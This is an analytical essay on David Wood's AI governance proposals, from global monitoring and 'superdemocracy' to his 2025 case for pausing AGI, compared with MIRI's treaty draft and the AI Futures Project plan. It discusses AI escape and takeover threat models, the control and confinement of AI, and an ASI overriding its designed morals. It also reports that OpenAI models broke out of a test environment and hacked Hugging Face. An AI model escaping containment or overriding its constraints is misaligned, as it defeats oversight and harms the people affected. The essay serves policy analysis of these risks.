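Wood hopes most developers will comply willingly once they understand the danger and see that cheats gain nothing. For the rest, he proposes in Transpolitica's *Key success factors* "pervasive surveillance" to detect violations and a network of countries that would isolate violators anywhere and cut off their resources. The network could begin with a small group such as the G7 and expand. In Transpolitica's *Growing a coalition of the willing*, he adds parliaments, professional organisations, transnational bodies such as the European Union and the African Union, and individual readers.

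Such a coalition could probably cut off a small rogue laboratory's money and chips, but it would have much more trouble with a great power. The United States belongs to the G7 and is home to several of the leading AI companies, so the network would depend on America disciplining its own industry. China does not belong to the G7. By July 2026 Wood was listing this problem among his open questions. He asked how trustworthy institutions could gain enough strength that the most powerful actors "cannot simply opt out of them", and conceded that the most capable organisations may have strong incentives to ignore the rules.

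The surveillance is the most controversial part of the plan. Wood starts with weapons of mass destruction and a joke by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Wood argues that if more and more people can do terrible damage, somebody has to watch for the few who would, and for reckless developers who might do it by accident. He compares these developers to drunk drivers, who can't refuse a breath test on privacy grounds.

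In Transpolitica's *Trustable monitoring* he tries to make this acceptable by separating powers. One body does the monitoring, a second oversees it, and elected politicians, courts, journalists and researchers check both. His model is MI5, the British security service, which answers to its own internal supervisors, an independent commissioner's office and a committee of Parliament. He also points out that his other comparisons, such as patients letting their doctor see their records, are weaker because a would-be bomber doesn't consent to being monitored, so the monitors would have to keep some of their methods secret. The public would then have to trust a system it couldn't fully inspect, which is hard to reconcile with his rejection of opacity.

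In February 2023 Wood invited proposals for "middle ways" that would monitor AI systems globally without creating an autocracy. Some people conclude that if safety requires global monitoring, and global monitoring requires an autocratic world government, the risk from AGI can't be so bad. Their worry about autocracy is reasonable, but it doesn't make the risk any smaller.

### Superdemocracy

Wood repeatedly returns to the problem that monitoring is safe only if the authorities are trustworthy, and that skilled regulators won't want to work for incompetent authorities. In Transpolitica's *Uplifting politics* he accepts that regulators are often out of touch, that they slow companies down and that the biggest firms can capture them. He thinks the answer is better regulators, with proper careers for people who understand both technology and law, and better politicians for them to work with.

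Wood calls his proposed system "superdemocracy", a democracy that uses technology and stronger institutions to make better decisions. Software would check politicians' facts and logic as they spoke, and simulations would test proposed laws. Through liquid voting, citizens could lend their votes on a given topic to someone they trust. Randomly chosen citizens' assemblies would examine difficult questions, and a "House of AI" would suggest revisions to legislation. Wood would also weaken political parties, because they reward loyalty over honesty about a policy's faults. He favours proportional representation, partly because it helps new parties enter parliament.

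Some of these ideas don't need advanced AI, and countries could try them soon. A House of AI is riskier because, if legislators came to rely on its advice, whoever supplied its software would gain influence over the laws that regulate that software. The system would therefore need the same audits as any other powerful system. Timing is also a problem, since electoral reform can take decades and Wood considered it credible in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2030. He hopes to proceed step by step, but AI companies may be moving much faster.

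### Transhumanism and its critics

Wood has wanted to change politics since before he wrote the principles. He founded the think tank Transpolitica in January 2015, and *Futurist David Wood on Transhumanism* (Danaylov, 2015) also lists him as treasurer of the Transhumanist Party in the UK. Transhumanists believe that people may and should use technology to go beyond present human limits, including ageing. Wood also calls his politics technoprogressive, meaning he welcomes radical technology but wants democratic regulation and widely shared benefits. In its manifesto, reproduced in part in Tekgnostics' *Transpolitica* (2015), Transpolitica promised to work with politicians of all parties.

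When Transpolitica announced RAFT 2035, a set of goals for the following 15 years, it explained that the word "transhumanist" had "moved into the background" because it tended to provoke hostile reactions. "Technoprogressive" had become less prominent for a similar reason. Wood planned to publish RAFT in January 2020, but by 2021 he was using the first label prominently again, in the subtitle of *Vital Foresight*, *The Case for Active Transhumanism*. "Technoprogressive" is in the title of his July 2026 post.

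Some of the hostility is based on an argument. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism, as listed in *TESCREAL* from Gebru's research institute, DAIR. In their paper, which DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* introduces, Gebru and Torres argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI grew out of Anglo-American eugenics, the movement to improve the human population by controlling who had children. Transhumanism is an obvious target because it also aims to produce better humans. The paper's subtitle also mentions "the promise of utopia", and Wood has written that AI could enable a life better than the paradises of philosophers and religions.

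After Mindplex Magazine interviewed Torres, Wood replied there with *Against Contractionism*. By "contractionism" he means reducing varied people and ideas to one crude label. He offers himself as a counterexample, since he is a transhumanist but rejects longtermism, which he defines as the belief that the needs of vast numbers of future people can outweigh those of people alive now. He worries about disaster for the living. He admits that transhumanism, like the Singularity, has a "shadow" of bad attitudes, but says these depart from its core values. He would rather people worried about accelerationism (developing technology as fast as possible) and successionism (welcoming the replacement of humans by AI).

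Wood shows that the acronym is a poor guide to what any individual thinks. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, also questions whether the label is informative. But Globaia's summary of the TESCREAL paper notes that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views, and that the paper's claim is about the ideologies driving the race to AGI. That claim could be true even if Wood rejects longtermism. His evidence against it is mainly his experience that longtermist arguments don't guide daily decisions in Silicon Valley, and he never discusses eugenics in his reply.

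His 2026 commitments come closer to an answer. Under them, nobody should treat any group as expendable, disabled people must face no threat of involuntary death, and medicine should overcome disability "where desired". Those rules would exclude the coercion that made eugenics notorious. They don't refute the historical claim about where the ideas came from, and people can still object to ranking human lives as higher and lower.

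### The Oligarch Control Problem

The commitments also respond to a danger Wood described seven months earlier in *The Oligarch Control Problem* (December 2025). He argues there that the few people who own AGI could become as hard to control as a superintelligent machine. The owners would gain their power at the economic singularity, while superintelligent machines would gain theirs at the technological singularity.

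Wood lists parallel dangers from oligarchs and from ASIs. He argues that people can't rely on rivals of either kind to keep one another in check, because each would fear an attack, especially if a new advance gave one of them a brief advantage, and would be tempted to strike first. He also argues that good character is not a reliable safeguard, since an oligarch who behaved well while gaining power may change when survival is at stake, and an ASI may override the morals its designers gave it. In his view, either could be dangerous without being evil, because of the incentives it would face. He warns that once either singularity has arrived, everyone else has lost their leverage.

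The comparison works well for incentives and timing. Governments have relied on ordinary people for taxes and labour, which gave them some bargaining power. If AGI does the work, a strike achieves nothing, so it is safer to set limits on its owners beforehand.

It works less well for the kind of power involved. Oligarchs, unlike an AGI, have families, reputations and addresses. Courts can break up their companies, and other people know roughly what humans want. More importantly, the owners are powerful only while their AGI obeys them, so the oligarch problem arises only if someone has solved much of the control problem. Research that makes AI more obedient to its owners could reduce the danger from machines while increasing the danger from people. The matching lists don't show this, but in July 2026 Wood warns that human control "is not enough" if the people who hold it are unaccountable.

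The owners might not keep their power either. Beren (2024) points out in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* that feudal aristocrats controlled the political system when the industrial revolution began and still lost relative power. This precedent isn't very reassuring for everyone else, since industrialists needed workers and, on Wood's assumptions, the owners of AGI would need hardly any. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, thinks humans could gradually lose control of the future even if AIs faithfully followed their operators' goals, according to Wilbin's summary of an interview with him. Competition might push the oligarchs to hand over one decision after another to AIs, in which case the economic singularity would lead into the technological one without any machine rebelling.

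Wood's remedies for oligarchs include antitrust law, greater liability for harm and constitutional limits on who may own the next generation of AI. In July 2026 he added funds that would give citizens part-ownership of AI, and taxes that rely less on wages. Courts can enforce these measures against people and companies within their jurisdiction, but not against an ASI that nobody controlled. For that danger, the December list relies on limits on computing hardware and an international agreement to prevent anyone from building ASI too early.

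## From steering AGI to pausing it

Wood came to support such an agreement slowly. Under his 2022 principles, companies could build AGI if they did it carefully. Three years later, he wanted them to hold off building it until the world had good reason to think it would turn out well.

### Why the book doubted a ban

In Transpolitica's *To AGI or not AGI?*, a chapter near the end of *The Singularity Principles*, Wood asked whether people should resist every attempt to move from narrow AI (which handles particular tasks) to AGI. He saw three difficulties. A ban would have to cover the whole world, or the work would continue wherever it remained legal. Many people would hate to give up AGI's possible help with cancer or climate change. And nobody could say which research to forbid. Four DeepMind researchers had argued in 2021 that systems which learn by trial and error to maximise a reward might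 become generally intelligent if powerful enough. Most of their colleagues disagreed, but if the four were right, enlarging an existing system could produce AGI. Almost any other improvement might also bring AGI closer, and Wood thought it "extremely unlikely" that anyone could halt all such improvements.

He did accept that the world might agree to do without AGI if somebody made a compelling case that it was too risky even under his principles, and if lesser technologies could solve the same problems. In the meantime, he proposed devoting as much effort and as many resources to making AI safe and beneficial as to making it more capable. This is easier to accept than a ban, but it also has a boundary problem. A technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count the same work on either side. Equal spending also wouldn't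 guarantee equal progress on safety and capability.

### Controlling machines and controlling companies

That December, in *Rethinking*, Wood (2022) separated the question of whether humans can keep control of an AGI from the question of whether society can control the companies that might build one. He considered both very hard, but thought controlling the companies was less hard and more urgent, and said he had written his 21 principles mainly for that problem. The distinction makes a pause easier to defend, because a government can stop a company from training a model without knowing how to control the model itself.

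He also returned to an idea he had rejected in the book, that AGI should only give advice. Perhaps narrow AIs could operate equipment while more general ones made recommendations to people. A failure by a narrow system would do limited damage, and people would decide whether to act on the general system's recommendations. This would work only if the narrow systems stayed narrow despite commercial pressure and the advisers never developed dangerous goals. Wood was far from sure of either, but thought humanity was "short of other options".

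### From hustle to a pause

In February 2023 Wood still opposed trying to stop AI everywhere. On dw2 he discussed a 2022 survey of 327 researchers in computational linguistics, 36% of whom agreed that decisions by AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. He sorted people's reactions to such warnings into denial, sabotage, trust and hustle.

Deniers dismissed the danger, and Wood suspected they often did so because they couldn't bear to think about it. His examples of sabotage were Eliezer Yudkowsky's suggestions to destroy the server farms that train AI and to pay the best researchers to lie on a beach. His example of trust was Ben Goertzel, the founder of SingularityNET, who hoped to build compassionate AGIs and do good alongside them. Wood chose hustle, meaning urgent work to improve the odds. For instance, he wanted to find out why the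 safety initiatives that followed two well-known conferences in 2015 and 2017 had achieved so little.

Calling every attempt at a worldwide halt "sabotage" was unfair, since governments can stop things by law. But Wood had a good answer to a reader who did favour sabotage. The reader argued that people should wreck any project they thought might end humanity, even if nine out of ten turned out to be harmless. Wood replied that avoiding extinction can't override everything else, because that would also justify killing everyone with an IQ above 85 to prevent AGI.

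A year later he joined about a dozen people at the Panama summit to look for ways to prevent an AI catastrophe. Wood (2024), in *Notes from BGI24*, recorded 13 ideas and found a serious flaw in all but one, which was to ask well-understood narrow AIs for more ideas. Licences for buying large quantities of advanced chips would gain time, but only until better algorithms and cheaper hardware let more people build powerful systems. He now thought it "trivially easy" to turn an AI that only advises into one that acts, by linking it to another AI or having a person carry out its suggestions.

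The missing step in his change of mind came in November 2024. On dw2 he set out four policies:

1. Let many organisations pursue ASI and urge them to be careful.
2. Allow only one organisation in the world to pursue it.
3. Prevent everyone from taking specific steps towards ASI until it is clear how to make it safe.
4. Pause all significant improvements in AI.

He preferred to pause ASI, because careful companies would lose a race to careless ones, and even a single, closely supervised project might create something that escaped. It would be harder to win support for pausing all new AI, because that would also stop the improvements people want. He proposed guaranteeing a share of the benefits from safer AI to countries that gave up their own ambitions, and said that any agreement must include the United States and China.

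Wood also challenged the common view that a pause could only be brief. He argued that narrow AI might improve monitoring as fast as developers improved training, that fewer people would want to build unsafe ASI once they understood it, and that the benefits of passive AI would make those who still wanted to build it more patient. These are reasonable hopes, but he had no evidence that monitoring would keep up, and in February he had expected hardware controls to weaken over time.

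### The August 2025 case

Wood (2025) announced his new priority in *The biggest blockages to successful governance of advanced AI*, a review of Jerome Glenn's book *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*. Glenn, who directs the Millennium Project, drew on 55 experts from six major regions and an online panel of 229 participants. He insists that AGI needs separate attention because people discussing present-day AI keep putting it off. Wood, who had worked on the book himself, warmly recommended it but said that governing AGI as it arrives was no longer his first concern. He would rather pause any new kind of AI that could lead to self-improving AGI until the world could justifiably be highly confident of getting a beneficial AGI instead of a catastrophic one.

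He thinks five steps would make this possible:

1. Show beyond doubt that superintelligence could cause a disaster within decades or even years, so that the public treats it as urgent.
2. Find the bottlenecks where controls are easiest to apply, such as large clusters of AI chips and the few companies essential to making the most advanced ones.
3. Check compliance with independent auditors, and install tamperproof means of shutting systems down remotely.
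4. Explain how people can obtain the benefits they hope for from superintelligence more safely under these controls than in a race.
5. Begin with simpler agreements between fewer countries, and strengthen them as support grows.

Wood compares the pause with letting AGI development continue under regulation. Regulation would preserve innovation, but it might be too slow or too weak, and competition could undermine it. A pause would give safety researchers more time, but governments would have to define the forbidden research, catch anyone who carried on secretly, and keep the pause from lasting indefinitely. He favours the pause for long-term safety and admits that it is harder to achieve. The two approaches overlap more than his comparison suggests, because a pause also needs treaties and inspectors. Governments would have to build much of the regulatory system before they could enforce a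 pause.

### The odds

Wood included a diagram of possible futures with his case for a pause. He put the chance that the world would pause its rush towards AGI at about 2/3. Because he expects huge disruption of one kind or another, he put the chance that life in 2045 would be roughly unchanged at 1/12. He called all the figures ballpark estimates. He said disaster could follow either a pause or a rush, but was much more likely after a rush.

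One commenter put the chance of a pause at 1%, and another called a pause impossible. To see how much this matters, suppose, using invented figures, that the risk of disaster is 20% if the world pauses and 60% if it doesn't.

| Chance of a pause | Calculation | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 2/3 (Wood) | 2/3 × 20% + 1/3 × 60% | 33% |
| 10% (invented) | 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 60% | 56% |
| 1% (the commenter) | 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 60% | 59.6% |

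The commenter should be far more worried than Wood, but both can agree that pausing is safer, since the risk is 20% with a pause and 60% without one, however likely a pause is. On these figures, each extra percentage point of probability for a pause lowers the overall risk by 0.4 points, whether the chance rises from 1% to 2% or from 66% to 67%. The sceptics can reasonably say that campaigning won't produce that extra point, and that the effort would do more good elsewhere.

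One weakness of the ranking is that the gap between 20% and 60% may overstate what a pause would achieve. A world that managed to agree on a pause would probably have unusually sensible governments, which might have handled AGI better even without one. Part of the gap would then be due to the governments.

### Would governments agree?

Wood's main precedent is the nuclear arms race. In the 1980s scientists warned that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter, and he believes this helped change American and Soviet leaders' attitudes. The precedent shows that rivals who distrust each other can cooperate when both see that winning would ruin them. But those leaders already knew that nuclear weapons were dangerous, whereas many people doubt that superintelligence is. AI also makes money and cures diseases until it becomes a threat.

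Some commenters said that some AI organisations are ungovernable. Wood answered that none is, "given sufficient public will and/or political will", and pointed to powerful companies in China and America that have complied with government controls. The examples are fair, but "sufficient" makes his claim nearly true by definition, and the dispute is about whether there will be enough will. Chatham House, the London policy institute, considers enforceable AI agreements currently politically untenable for both countries because they are competing for economic and security advantages.

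The United Nations has given Wood a little encouragement. In May 2025 he promoted the report that an expert panel under Glenn had written for the council of former General Assembly presidents. The panel, which included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, warned of an irreversible loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure and extreme concentrations of power. It recommended an observatory to give early warning of AGI, a certification system, a study of whether to create a UN agency, and an international convention that would include "red lines or tripwires" on development. These are mostly governance measures, though a red line could lead to a pause if developers reached it.

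Wood said at the time that he was pessimistic about the General Assembly ever paying enough attention. On 26 August 2025, the day after he published his case for a pause, the Assembly passed resolution 79/325, which established an international scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments. These may help with the first of his five steps, but neither has the power to license or halt AI development.

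### What a pause would forbid

Another commenter, Bill Trowbridge, asked Wood how to distinguish better AI from AGI. He suggested that if nobody can, people will keep making better AI until it becomes AGI. Wood had made the same objection to a ban in 2022. He replied that people don't give up every time a problem looks hard, and recommended *A Narrow Path*, a set of proposals from the campaign group ControlAI. The proposals would prohibit AIs that can break out of their environment or improve other AIs at machine speed, and would require licences for training and for large amounts of computing power. In 2024 Wood had called them as good a starting point as any he had seen, but conceded that permitted changes might still unexpectedly produce dangerous abilities.

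In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, gave a more exact answer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, drafts a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, so it would be illegal to train it again. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored building.

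Inspectors can check a number like this without deciding what counts as AGI. But it is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because the same amount of computing produces a more capable model. The draft therefore also restricts research into better algorithms, which is much harder to police than large stocks of chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their agreement doesn't exist. They estimate that if America paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused without enforcing the rules elsewhere, somebody else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

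In July 2026 the forecasters of the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan that is easier to win support for. It describes a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the project, the two countries would move nearly all AI chips into data centres that each could inspect. They would then raise a shared limit on AI's abilities. In the mid-2030s they would stop at the level of the top human geniuses and use AIs of that ability, under heavy guard, to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

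AIs like these meet Wood's definition of AGI. The forecasters' plan therefore pauses development between AGI and ASI, as he proposed in 2024. His August 2025 proposal would stop it earlier, unless the world already had good reason for confidence. MIRI's draft also aims to stop before AGI can automate AI research. The timing matters because the forecasters' plan depends on confining machines that may not share human goals, and Wood has long doubted that confinement would work.

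But the plan's supporters have a strong argument against waiting too long. The forecasters estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. A government that hid the rest might be able to build a dangerous AI after a decade or more. Treaties also lapse. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, was suspended in 2023 and expired in 2026. Wood's pause has no end date and would last until researchers met a standard of confidence, which they might not do for decades.

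In the comments, one reader of the plan also objected that limits on data centres won't help if researchers publish a method that works on modest hardware. A defender replied that the AI Futures Project does propose to slow progress in algorithms, but that forbidding researchers to share ideas would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. According to Axios' *First look*, the project recognises the political obstacles but thinks it is still worth recommending what would be good, even if its audience probably won't listen.

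### The companies' own pauses

Some AI companies did stop part of their work in 2026. OpenAI suspended some training after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that many other OpenAI workloads were still waiting for security upgrades in August. OpenAI's rival Anthropic also paused some training, Fortune (2026) reported, and both companies were reportedly preparing to go public at the time.

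These decisions are evidence against the commenter's view that a pause is impossible, since two fierce competitors stopped some work with a great deal of money at stake. They are weak evidence for Wood's estimate of 2/3, because each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and OpenAI was repairing its security, a much smaller task than finding out how to make AGI beneficial. Wood hasn't revised the estimate in any of his three blog posts from 2026.

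### Safer AI as cheap clean energy

A pause would be easier to achieve if people didn't see it as a sacrifice. In November 2025 Wood compared the problem to climate change. While clean energy costs more than dirty energy, campaigners must plead with people to give something up, and some of them will look for reasons to doubt the science. Once clean energy is cheaper, people switch for their own benefit. Likewise, he argues, developers would happily abandon dangerous methods if safer kinds of AI could deliver cures and clean power just as quickly. His candidates include Bengio's "Scientist AI" and the "Tool AI" favoured by Anthony Aguirre, which would be transparent and easy to control, with no will of their own.

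Wood admits that this analogy oversimplifies, because powerful interests defend the status quo in both cases and the line between safe and dangerous AI is hard to draw. The analogy has two further problems. Electricity from a wind farm does the same job as electricity from coal, but many customers want an AI that acts for them, so a system without autonomy may be a worse product. The harm from carbon emissions is also cumulative, so 90% of energy users could prevent most of it by switching. Even if 90% of AI developers switched, the remaining 10% could still build the system that escapes. A treaty would therefore still be needed, though attractive alternatives would reduce the number of people it had to restrain.

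### Ageing mice and the rush to superintelligence

Some people want superintelligence quickly because they expect it to cure ageing. They reason that a misaligned AI might kill everyone but ageing certainly will, and that about 100,000 more people die with each day of delay. Wood (2026), in *Removing the pressure to rush*, proposes to weaken this motive by showing that scientists can make progress against ageing with existing AI.

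The number of deaths during a delay is a weaker argument for rushing than it sounds. At 100,000 deaths a day, a one-year delay would mean 36.5 million deaths, or about 0.45% of the world's population, even if superintelligence would have prevented all of them from the moment it arrived. Counting only people alive today, a one-year pause would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by more than about half a percentage point.

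Wood's plan depends on experiments with ordinary mice aged 18 months, which is middle age for animals that live 30 months on average. Researchers would give them several treatments that repair different kinds of damage, such as clearing out worn-out cells and partially resetting others. Success would mean at least doubling both the average and the maximum remaining lifespan, with the maximum measured at the 90th percentile. The average mouse would then live to at least 42 months. Wood compares this to 50-year-olds living to 110 on average instead of 80.

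A first study, from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Their benefits added up but fell short of the target. The second will use eight, probably giving each more than once, and will examine which treatments help or hinder one another. Its pilot phase was under way in February 2026. Wood thinks a third study is more likely than the second to succeed by the end of 2030.

He offers little evidence that success would make anyone more cautious about AI. He says he has often heard the argument from ageing, and he acknowledges that profit, geopolitics and prestige also drive developers. But he cites no survey of how many developers are in a hurry because of ageing, or whether promising results in mice would slow them down. His historical examples, such as the protein data that made DeepMind's AlphaFold possible, show only that AI needs good experimental data. Researchers could test his hypothesis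 cheaply by telling some AI developers about promising results on ageing, telling others nothing, and asking both groups how much risk they would accept.

Wood also has an interest in the answer, because he helps run the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which conducts the mouse studies, and he ends his argument by asking readers to donate to it. He presents the research as an addition to work on alignment, regulation and "selective AI pauses". It could be worth funding for its medical value alone, but it may come too late to slow AI. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2030 unless governments intervene.
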